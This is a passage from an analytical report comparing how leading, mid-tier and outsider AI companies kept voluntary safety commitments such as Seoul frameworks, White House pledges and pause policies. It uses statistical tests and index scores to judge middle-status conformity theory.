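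A smaller voluntary scheme, which doesn't offer that legal advantage, separates the leaders from part of the mid-tier. In February 2025 the G7 countries launched a questionnaire on safety practices, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent substantive replies, while Meta, xAI and Mistral sent nothing. The institute doesn't track Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia, so this comparison includes only two mid-tier companies.

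Counting outsiders requires a list of companies compiled for another purpose. The 13 developers in the 2025 transparency index can serve as that list, though researchers chose them partly for their prominence. At Seoul, all three leaders on the list signed, as did all three mid-tier companies and two of the seven outsiders (IBM and Mistral). The same two outsiders and Writer signed the EU Code. Outsiders sign less often than bigger companies on this measure too, but some of the gap at Seoul must come from who was invited.

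### From signing to publishing after Seoul

The fact that only some companies were invited to sign is less of a problem when the comparison includes only companies that signed. Every company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025, and anyone can check whether it did.

The most careful count is by SaferAI, the non-profit behind Stelling and colleagues' study of safety frameworks. It found that 12 signatories had published frameworks and six had not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same 12.

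| Tier | Published a framework | Did not publish | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | – | 3 of 3 |
| Mid-tier | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI | – | 5 of 5 |
| Outsiders | Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, TII, Z.ai | 4 of 10 |

With so few companies, a gap like this could be luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if rank made no difference. Six of the 18 companies failed to publish, and there are 18,564 ways to choose six companies from 18. Only 210 of them consist entirely of the ten outsiders. The one-sided probability is therefore:

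210 / 18,564 ≈ 0.011, or about 1 in 88.

The top two tiers together probably published more reliably than the outsiders, but middle-status conformity and the case for leaders both predict that. Choosing between them requires comparing leaders with mid-tier companies, and both groups published every time.

A single mid-tier company failing to publish would not have shown a difference either, because five of the eight companies are mid-tier and a lone failure would fall among them by chance 5 times in 8. If four mid-tier companies and no leaders had failed to publish, the probability of that split arising by chance would still have been 7%. The result would have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance only if all five mid-tier companies had broken the promise and no leader had. Publication is too easy a step, and the groups are too small, for a yes-or-no count to reveal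 a difference between the leaders and the mid-tier.

### How firm the result is

The total of 18 leaves out two signatories, IBM and Samsung. METR lists them separately because IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, while Samsung published one only for AI that runs on its devices. Outsiders published less often than the other signatories however these two are counted. If neither is counted as having published a framework, 4 of the 12 outsiders published one and the probability falls to 0.004, while counting both raises it to 0.024.

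A stricter reading of the deadline weakens the evidence of a gap more, but doesn't eliminate it. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and released its final version that August. If a draft doesn't count, the top two tiers have one failure among eight, and the probability rises to 0.057, just above the usual 5% threshold. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied an even stricter standard and found at the time of the summit that most of the original 16 signatories had missed some component of the promise, including Meta and xAI as well as Mistral.

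The late joiners also make the comparison harder to interpret. Nvidia signed only days before the summit, when it presumably knew whether it would have a framework ready. Magic and the three leaders had published frameworks by the month they signed, so the promise to publish required nothing new of them.

Leaving those four out better shows which labs kept their promises when they still had work to do. All five mid-tier labs published, compared with three of the nine remaining outsiders. If rank made no difference, the probability of a split this uneven would be 0.028. This gives reasonable support to the part of middle-status conformity that predicts mid-tier labs will conform more than outsiders. It can't test whether they conform more than leaders, because no leaders remain in the comparison.

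Home country could also explain the whole pattern. All eight companies in the top two tiers are American. Nine of the ten American companies in the count published, compared with three of the eight from elsewhere. Fisher's test gives a probability of about 0.03 for that split, so nationality predicts publication nearly as well as rank does. Only the outsiders include both American and foreign companies, so only they could help separate the effect of nationality from that of rank. One of the two American outsiders published (Magic did, Inflection didn't), as did three of the eight foreign ones, but these groups are far too small to support a conclusion.

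All three Chinese companies that signed are among the six that failed to publish. Without them, 4 of the 7 outsiders published, and the probability for rank is 0.08. Z.ai, at least, had domestic commitments to satisfy that did not require a Seoul-style framework, so its failure to publish may reflect which government it answers to.

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai, and METR's list had none from the other four as of December 2025. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU Code, whose signatories submit their frameworks to the AI Office. But Mistral promised in Seoul to publish its framework, and it is more than a year late.

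### What SaferAI found in the frameworks

A company can satisfy a yes-or-no count with a few vague pages. SaferAI's researchers therefore scored the contents of all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, most of which come from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria belong to four parts with equal weight:

- risk identification, which covers how a company finds out what could go wrong;
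- risk analysis, which covers how much risk it will accept and how it will measure it;
- risk treatment, which covers what it will do to reduce the risk;
- governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

Each criterion is scored from 0% (not mentioned in the framework) to 100% (nobody could reasonably ask for more). One criterion is how often a company will test its models. Anthropic scored 100% because it gave both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver, which promised tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, scored 90%. Most of the 12 companies scored 10% or less because they didn't commit to a regular schedule.

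One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency. They gave less credit for what a company "may" do than for what it "will" do. They assessed only the frameworks, so a company with a well-written framework could score highly even if it did little in practice.

| Company | Tier | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
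|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leader | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Leader | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | Outsider | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Mid-tier | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google | Leader | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Amazon | Mid-tier | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| Microsoft | Mid-tier | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Nvidia | Mid-tier | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
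| xAI | Mid-tier | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Magic | Outsider | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | Outsider | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | Outsider | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

All of these scores are low, partly because the researchers set an ideal standard that no AI company yet meets. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so each company could score much higher using only provisions that already exist.

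The leaders' frameworks average 29%, the mid-tier's 18% and the outsiders' 13%, and the order is the same in all four parts. The mid-tier frameworks were clearly worse than the leaders', which counts against the idea that mid-tier companies are the most anxious to look respectable. Of the 56 ways to pick three companies from the top two tiers, only one (Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) gives a higher average than the actual leaders, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

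This comparison is better evidence on leaders and the mid-tier than any list of signatures, because every company had the same task and the scores vary enough to show a difference. It counts against middle-status conformity, but not very strongly, because the leaders' average depends on two companies.

### Google, G42 and other exceptions

Google scored 20%, one point below Meta and well behind the other two market leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. If market rank alone made companies write better frameworks, Google should have scored near the top. The argument about shared reputations could explain the gap, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI, but Cohere and Magic also specialise in AI and came last and third from last. Anthropic and OpenAI had been working on their frameworks since 2023, longer than anyone else, and that practice may explain part of their lead.

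Whether Google ranks above Meta depends on what a rating measures. SaferAI attributes Meta's slight lead to its firmer commitments on threat modelling and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google more often used wording that left it free to decide later. Other ratings that also consider research and published test results put Google ahead. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. On those grades, every leader is ahead of both mid-tier companies, though Google is only slightly ahead of Meta.

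G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third overall, which no theory based on rank would predict for an outsider. It scored 90% both for setting up a management committee on AI risk and for promising yearly external audits of its compliance. However, SaferAI's researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Even if they scored it fairly, a company advised by the people who later grade it will know which features they value. Without G42, the outsiders' average falls from 13% to 10%, and the difference between the tiers becomes more regular.

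On governance, the study found that the companies with the best models don't consistently lead. Of the five it treats as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), three scored below the median of 20%. Google scored 12%, third from the bottom, and its framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without saying which. Naver scored 10% overall but, like OpenAI, earned 90% on board oversight, because its board or a risk committee has the final say.

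Microsoft (25%) and Amazon (21%) did somewhat better here than Google but much worse than the far younger Anthropic (49%), although old, heavily regulated companies might be expected to do well because they are used to boards and auditors. The researchers suggest that these companies either haven't applied their existing governance to AI or haven't described it in their frameworks. Companies with weaker models may also feel less outside pressure to explain themselves. That would support the scrutiny argument for leaders, but Google gets plenty of scrutiny and wrote one of the least informative documents on this point.

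### Do mid-tier frameworks look the most alike?

The orchestra study suggested a different kind of middle-status conformity, in which those in the middle resemble their peers without necessarily being the best. A rough test using the SaferAI scores is to measure how far each company's score on each of the four parts lies from the median for that part, then average the four distances. A small average means the company's framework has typical strengths and weaknesses.

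| Tier | Average distance from the median |
|---|---|
| Leaders | 12 points |
| Mid-tier | 5 points |
| Outsiders | 8 points |

Mid-tier companies' frameworks score closest to the median, and Amazon's is the closest, at about 2 points away. This pattern would appear if mid-tier companies imitated the other frameworks, but also if quality rose steadily with rank, because companies in the middle would then score near the median. Comparing the frameworks' wording would be a better test, since two documents can earn the same score with quite different contents.

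Mid-tier companies show little sign of extra effort on the features that specialists value. On external audits, G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% and Google 10%. Microsoft, Meta and xAI, all mid-tier companies, also scored 10% each. These three mentioned outside expertise in passing but didn't commit to an audit.

Mid-tier labs come closer to the leaders on one demanding criterion, a clear policy to stop development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI tied for the best score, 50%, and each lab's policy had qualifications that could let it continue development. This hedging at every rank is unsurprising, since stopping would be so expensive.

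A mid-tier company that cared about its standing should also have kept its framework up to date after the deadline. As of December 2025, METR's list included updates from all three leaders, none of the four outsiders, and only one of the five mid-tier companies, xAI, whose update replaced a draft. The comparison favours the leaders, because their older frameworks have had more time to need revision, and a newer version can also be weaker. Still, four of the five mid-tier companies met the deadline and then did not update their frameworks, which looks more like compliance than concern about their standing. Meta has since issued a second version. According to the Future of Life Institute, several companies were revising their frameworks at the time, ahead of American and European legal deadlines.

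Companies outside the five that SaferAI classes as frontier earned the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Amazon, for instance, described its protections for model weights over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards, and Nvidia promised regular safety drills. The researchers point out that the leaders could learn from these companies. They also suggest that a company whose models are well behind the frontier can write an ambitious framework because it doesn't expect to have to act on it soon.

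## Who kept commitments once they became costly

Signing the White House commitments cost companies almost nothing, but keeping them could mean hiring people to attack new models, securing model weights and paying outsiders to report flaws. Wang and colleagues, who ranked Apple last, looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories was doing such things by the end of 2024.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

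Two of the researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors. They accepted only what a company had published itself, not leaks or press reports, so each company had a good deal of control over its own score.

| Company | Tier | Score | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader | 83.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
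| Anthropic | Leader | 80.0% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | Leader | 76.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Mid-tier | 73.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon | Mid-tier | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Meta | Mid-tier | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | Outsider | 53.3% | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia | Mid-tier | 50.0% | September 2023 | No |
| Salesforce | Outsider | 50.0% | September 2023 | No |
| Palantir | Outsider | 46.7% | September 2023 | No |
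| Cohere | Outsider | 43.3% | September 2023 | No |
| Scale AI | Outsider | 40.0% | September 2023 | No |
| Adobe | Outsider | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection | Outsider | 36.7% | July 2023 | No |
| Stability AI | Outsider | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Apple | Outsider | 13.3% | July 2024 | No |

The paper's main text also gives 36.7% for Palantir and Scale AI, but its indicator-by-indicator table and its averages support the figures above.

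The leaders average 80%, the mid-tier 64% and the outsiders 40%. Every leader scored higher than every mid-tier company, which would happen by chance 1 time in 35. That is fairly good evidence against middle-status conformity, though the margin was small because Google scored only one indicator higher than Microsoft.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum separates the companies even more neatly than rank does. Its six members average 74.4%, and the other ten companies average 40.7%. The July 2023 signatories also did better than the September group, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%. These groupings overlap so heavily that only two companies help to tell them apart. Inflection, an outsider that wasn't a Forum member, signed in July 2023 but scored no better than a typical outsider. Nvidia was in the mid-tier but signed later and wasn't a member, and it scored lower than IBM. Neither signing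 early nor being in the mid-tier seems to have been enough to produce a high score.

Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the early signatories did better only because they had more time. They suggest that those companies' practices already suited the commitments. If so, some of the high scores reflect what the companies would have done anyway.

Not all eight commitments are equally expensive to keep. Regrouping the study's indicators by tier gives the share that each tier met:

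| Commitment | Leaders | Mid-tier | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Sharing information on risks | 92% | 63% | 36% |
| Red-teaming | 89% | 50% | 11% |
| Public reporting | 86% | 79% | 51% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 83% | 50% | 11% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 63% | 44% |
| Protecting model weights | 56% | 25% | 11% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 44% | 50% | 26% |

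Mid-tier labs nearly match the leaders on public reporting, which mostly requires writing a document. They fall well behind on red-teaming, protecting model weights and rewarding people who report flaws, all of which need money and staff year after year. On those three commitments together, the leaders met 75% of the indicators, the mid-tier labs 41% and the outsiders 11%. Rank matters most here for norms that are moderately expensive to keep, as expected from the invented law-firm numbers, but the leaders conform most.

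Mid-tier companies scored highest only on the commitment to address society's greatest challenges, which covers work such as climate research and worker training. A large company with many lines of business can easily point to such projects. The watermarking scores are nearly meaningless because half of the 16 companies didn't make image or audio models and got the points automatically.

Because the scores measure disclosure, a careful company can still score badly. It might, for example, withhold details of how it guards its model weights because they could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also disagreed with some companies about what counted as keeping a commitment. Meta claimed to have kept the promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to a bug bounty programme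 that did not clearly cover its AI systems.

Anthropic, by contrast, kept a web page listing each of its commitments and what it had done about them. The leaders' advantage may therefore come partly from better record-keeping, but probably not entirely, because some indicators required an arrangement with an outside party. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did by signing agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

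### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent but covers fewer companies. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent a survey to each of the nine companies. Seven outside experts used the results to grade the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, where an A is 4.0 and a D is 1.0.

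The December 2025 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition.

| Company | Tier | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leader | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | Leader | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Leader | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | Mid-tier | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | Outsider | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba | Outsider | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
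| xAI | Mid-tier | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | Outsider | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Outsider | – | 0.33 | – |

In July the leaders averaged 2.3, the mid-tier 1.0 and the outsiders 0.6. The leaders scored much higher than the other two groups, but the mid-tier average covers only two companies. Meta scored higher than every outsider, while xAI scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba. The index doesn't cover Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia, so it can't show whether the mid-tier as a whole does better than the outsiders.

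Of the six areas, risk assessment comes closest to measuring follow-through, because reviewers looked at the tests companies had run on their current flagship models and disregarded promises. All three leaders got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and every outsider an F.

The leaders' tests had serious gaps too. No company had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and hardly any had independent experts check their evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time, so any dangers from that internal use would have arisen before the external results were in.

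xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh was more than a reshuffling of close scores. Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December, so a small change could have moved any of those companies several places, but xAI lost almost half its score. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. They belong to an area where xAI already had an F in December, so they can't explain the drop. Its grade for information sharing went from C to D and its grade for governance from D to F. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time, which left reviewers with less to credit.

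The institute both grades AI companies and campaigns on AI. Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) presents the December index alongside a contest called Keep the Future Human. Companies score better on one of the 37 indicators if they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and two of the seven reviewers founded their own advocacy groups. This advocacy is a good reason not to take the absolute grades too seriously. The ranking is less suspect, since the institute criticises the leaders at length and still puts them on top. But it could still favour the leaders, because an organisation worried about extreme risks will value research on those risks, and the leaders publish most of it.

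### The weakened promises to pause

A company can promise to stop at a dangerous threshold without losing anything until one of its models gets close to it. In the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, AI systems crossed thresholds that their own developers considered too serious for unrestricted release. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. By then, all three leading labs and Meta had weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally.

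| Company | Earlier position on pausing | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fell behind the model's abilities | Consider a delay, depending partly on competitors |
| OpenAI | Develop a model further only if its risk, after safeguards, was rated "high" or lower | Halt development at the "critical" level until safeguards are adequate, but possibly relax safeguards if rivals lack them |
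| Google DeepMind | Put development or deployment on hold, or add other precautions, if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready | Deploy once an internal body accepts the remaining risk |
| Meta | Stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level | Let the Chief AI Officer or a director decide whether to require more safeguards or approve release |

Anthropic's change was the most abrupt. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as a set of capability levels, each with safeguards that Anthropic considered necessary to keep risk acceptable. If the company couldn't put those safeguards in place, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

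Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is more demanding. For example, the industry should be able to make a strong argument that neither its products nor stolen model weights make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For the same risks, Anthropic mostly commits to maintaining or extending protections it already has and publishing more about what it finds.

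The new policy is stricter in some other ways. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. That description is partly fair, but an outside review of procedure can't replace the old promise, because a company could follow every procedure and still go ahead with a dangerous model.

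The changes at OpenAI, Google and Meta are harder to date and to measure. OpenAI's April 2025 framework still includes a halt at the highest risk level. The company's executives can reject its internal safety group's recommendations, but a board committee can reverse the executives' decision. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments. Meta's board oversees compliance but has no stated power over model releases.

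The index doesn't list xAI among the companies that retreated, but xAI's commitments were weaker to begin with. Its framework of August 2025 sets numerical thresholds but doesn't specify who must act when a model crosses one, and it allows that the benefits of releasing a model could outweigh a risk found in testing. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no framework to weaken. Counting retreats therefore makes the most committed companies look worst. Even after their retreats, the leaders' frameworks got better grades in July 2026 than any other company's.

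A weaker promise also doesn't always mean less careful behaviour. About two months after Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment, it was restricting access to Mythos, and the public had to wait until June for Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Holding back a finished model is different from halting training and costs less, but the lab still loses sales.

### How competitor-contingent clauses work

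OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both let the company relax a promise if its rivals don't match it. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to risks that another company's models already create, but only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's.

Anthropic's clause is broader. The company may justify going ahead with a model partly on the basis of marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth revision since February, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

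The case for such clauses is that restraint by one company may achieve little. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a company that withholds its own gives up revenue and influence without making anyone much safer. But small increases in risk add up. Suppose the models on the market create a 5% yearly chance of a major attack, and each new release with weak safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each company could truthfully call its own contribution small, but ten such releases would double the risk. OpenAI's first condition would rule out even one such release, while Anthropic's policy could allow it if the board and trust agreed.

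These clauses can also make safeguards in one tier depend on those in another. If OpenAI considers xAI a serious competitor, weak safeguards at xAI could give OpenAI grounds to loosen its own. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute saw the same pattern at all the developers and warned that it encourages a race to the bottom. The pattern resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the front-runner takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

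The Seoul promise to hold back any model that would cross a company's own risk thresholds has no explicit exception for what rivals do. A company might argue that the text allows it to define those thresholds using any relevant risk factor, including what competitors have already released. That reading is strained, but the wording is loose enough to permit it.

### The reasons companies gave

Anthropic blamed competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Firstpost reports a company statement that also mentioned the lack of effective regulation. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety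 restrictions to avoid slowing development*). OpenAI's clause depends on similar reasoning, but Meta's reasons are less clear.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal account, adds that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. On this view, readers who took the old policy as an unbreakable promise had misunderstood it, though the account concedes that it was easy to get that impression. Anthropic may well have gained some of its reputation from people who read the policy that way.

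These explanations don't fit Phillips and Zuckerman's account of secure leaders. Anthropic said it couldn't stop while others kept going, which is closer to the high-status Indian banks that broke rules to protect their position. But companies may give whichever reason sounds best, and they are unlikely to say publicly that they thought they could get away with it.

The order of events fits the theory a little better. OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026, and Meta published its weaker framework six weeks later. A mid-tier company worried about its standing would wait to weaken its commitments until the leaders had made doing so acceptable. But Meta is only one mid-tier company, and every company had a reason to rewrite its framework that spring because legal deadlines were approaching.

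Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have since said they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined, but no company offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such offer depends on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that outsiders can verify. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, said in comments published by the institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the frameworks, which still require safeguards, but it fairly describes what a clause that depends on competitors' actions could permit in the worst case.

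### Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it hadn't published the results. The card appeared about six weeks after the release.

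xAI had probably not broken a promise. It never signed the White House commitments, which require public reports on new models, and the Seoul commitments it did sign call for transparency without mentioning model cards. But it had clearly broken a norm, and middle-status conformity, a theory about norms, predicts that a mid-tier company anxious about its standing would have been especially careful to publish.

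Google, a leader, had done something similar in March 2025, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing a model card. Its delay was shorter, but it had less excuse because it had signed the White House commitments. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Both companies got bad publicity for their late model cards, but neither is known to have lost an important customer as a result.

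xAI's omission also did no lasting damage to its standing among the experts who grade AI companies. In December 2025, five months after Grok 4 came out, the Future of Life Institute still ranked xAI fourth, ahead of Meta.

### Whether leaders paid a smaller price

Middle-status conformity predicts that leaders can break a norm with little penalty but mid-tier companies can't. A good test would compare how the same audience reacted when a leader and a mid-tier company weakened the same commitment. Anthropic and Meta come closest to this, since they weakened their commitments within weeks of each other.

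Safety specialists criticized Anthropic harshly. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, subtitled "A Matter of Trust", credited Anthropic with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks, but objected that the company now relied on its own judgment of which arguments were reasonable instead of on firm barriers. These reactions fit the later version of the status theory, in which even a top firm can't safely do something that looks like a betrayal.

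The grades barely moved, however. Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, perhaps because of the new outside reviews. Meta's overall score rose by 0.22. Google's framework grade fell from C+ to C. If mid-tier companies lose more by retreating, Meta's score should have fallen more than Anthropic's, but it rose. The comparison is imperfect because Meta's new framework also gave more detail about its risks, and reviewers rewarded it for that.

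There is less evidence of how customers react. AI companies don't publish why business clients leave or stay, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic or Meta lost any by weakening their commitments. In the best-documented case, a company could damage its standing with a customer by keeping a commitment. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI has offered the military AI "without ideological constraints".

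In the Pentagon case, Anthropic did keep an expensive promise. It gave up a government contract to keep limits on how others could use its model, around the time it was loosening limits on its own development. Its competitors could presumably have taken the contract instead, so the argument that unilateral restraint is pointless would have applied there too. Anthropic may have treated the two commitments differently because the cost of a lost contract is known, whereas a pause in development could make a leading company lose its place at the frontier.

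Employees might react more strongly than customers, but no published count compares resignations at leaders and mid-tier companies after their retreats. Outsiders can also see more of what happens inside some companies than others. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the nine companies in the index to have published a whistleblowing policy, while reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Discontent at Meta may therefore be less visible, which would make the leaders' retreats seem to have upset staff more than Meta's did, even if staff were equally unhappy.

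There is almost no evidence of how investors reacted. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when they changed their frameworks, so they had no public share price to track. Google's and Meta's share prices respond to advertising, court cases and much else, so the effect of a revised safety document is unlikely to be visible. The only relevant fact is that, according to Slashdot's summary of the TIME report, Anthropic's board approved the new policy unanimously, whatever objections its investors may have had.

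Regulators have intervened most against the leading labs. In summer 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, after a directive had led Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*). The government was worried about what the models could do, particularly in hacking, and wasn't punishing broken promises, so a leading lab would face such restrictions even if it had kept every commitment.

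State laws may have given companies a financial reason to weaken a promise rather than keep it. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, and New York and Illinois have passed similar rules. A company can usually avoid the fine by weakening its framework first. Anthropic now has a compliance framework for its legal duties and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy for its voluntary commitments. The legal definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, while the voluntary policy uses the term only for much more extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence.

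The heaviest penalty could be new regulation, which would apply to companies that kept their commitments as well as those that didn't. In July 2026, Axios described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable replacement. By December, three serious bills in the US Congress proposed a new federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, and one of them would require a licence before release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

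## Whether the AI industry fits the conditions of status theory

Leading AI labs have kept more of their commitments than mid-tier labs have, which is the opposite of what the theory of middle-status conformity predicts. This counts against the theory only if AI is the kind of market it describes. Phillips and Zuckerman attached several conditions to their prediction. Prato and colleagues quote those conditions at length and point out that later researchers have rarely checked whether they hold.

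### The conditions

The status order must be stable enough that firms at the top feel secure breaking a norm, but not so stable that firms in the middle could break it without risking their position, since they would then have no reason to conform. Firms at the bottom must have largely given up on the main audience and have another one to turn to. Without a second audience, Phillips and Zuckerman argue, they "have little choice but to redouble their efforts" to look like members.

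For status theory to apply, the audience must also use the norm to judge which firms are serious, and breaking the norm must not be so discrediting that even a top firm would suffer.

Each condition supports a different part of the inverted U, so the pattern to expect depends on which of them fails.

| Condition | Pattern to expect if only this condition fails | In the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
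| The top is secure | Leaders conform about as much as the middle, so conformity rises and then levels off | Holds for the leaders as a group, but no single lab's lead is secure |
| The middle can fall by breaking the norm | The middle has no special reason to conform, so the peak disappears | Probably fails: mid-tier labs can fall, but for other reasons |
| The bottom has another audience | Outsiders conform too, so conformity is high everywhere except at the top | Holds for successful open developers and Chinese labs, fails for some small business suppliers |
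| The audience uses the norm to judge who is serious | Status makes no difference to conformity | Cannot be judged for customers |
| A breach doesn't discredit a top firm | Leaders conform about as much as the middle, so conformity rises and then levels off | Probably holds for customers, may fail for staff who care about safety |

Phillips and Zuckerman wanted researchers to measure these conditions and check whether the curve depends on them. That test would require data from many markets, and AI is a single market with few developers. One can still judge each condition separately for AI.

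### How stable the lab rankings are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score for each model. By this score, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the top model has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In some of those changes, a lab probably overtook its own model, since Globaia counts only 12 changes between labs in Epoch AI's data since GPT-4.

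The leading labs' ranking by revenue has changed too. Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the same quarter of 2026, when it passed OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), which draws partly on a Wall Street Journal report.

Spending by American businesses shows a closer contest. Data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 41% to 39% in May 2026 (Begeek, *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels*, 2026). By August OpenAI was catching up, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had won less business than expected, according to Ramp's data on more than 70,000 companies (Chang, *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, 2026). Ramp's customers may not be typical of American business, but analysts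 rely on such data because neither lab is publicly traded or discloses its finances (Kitson, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, 2026).

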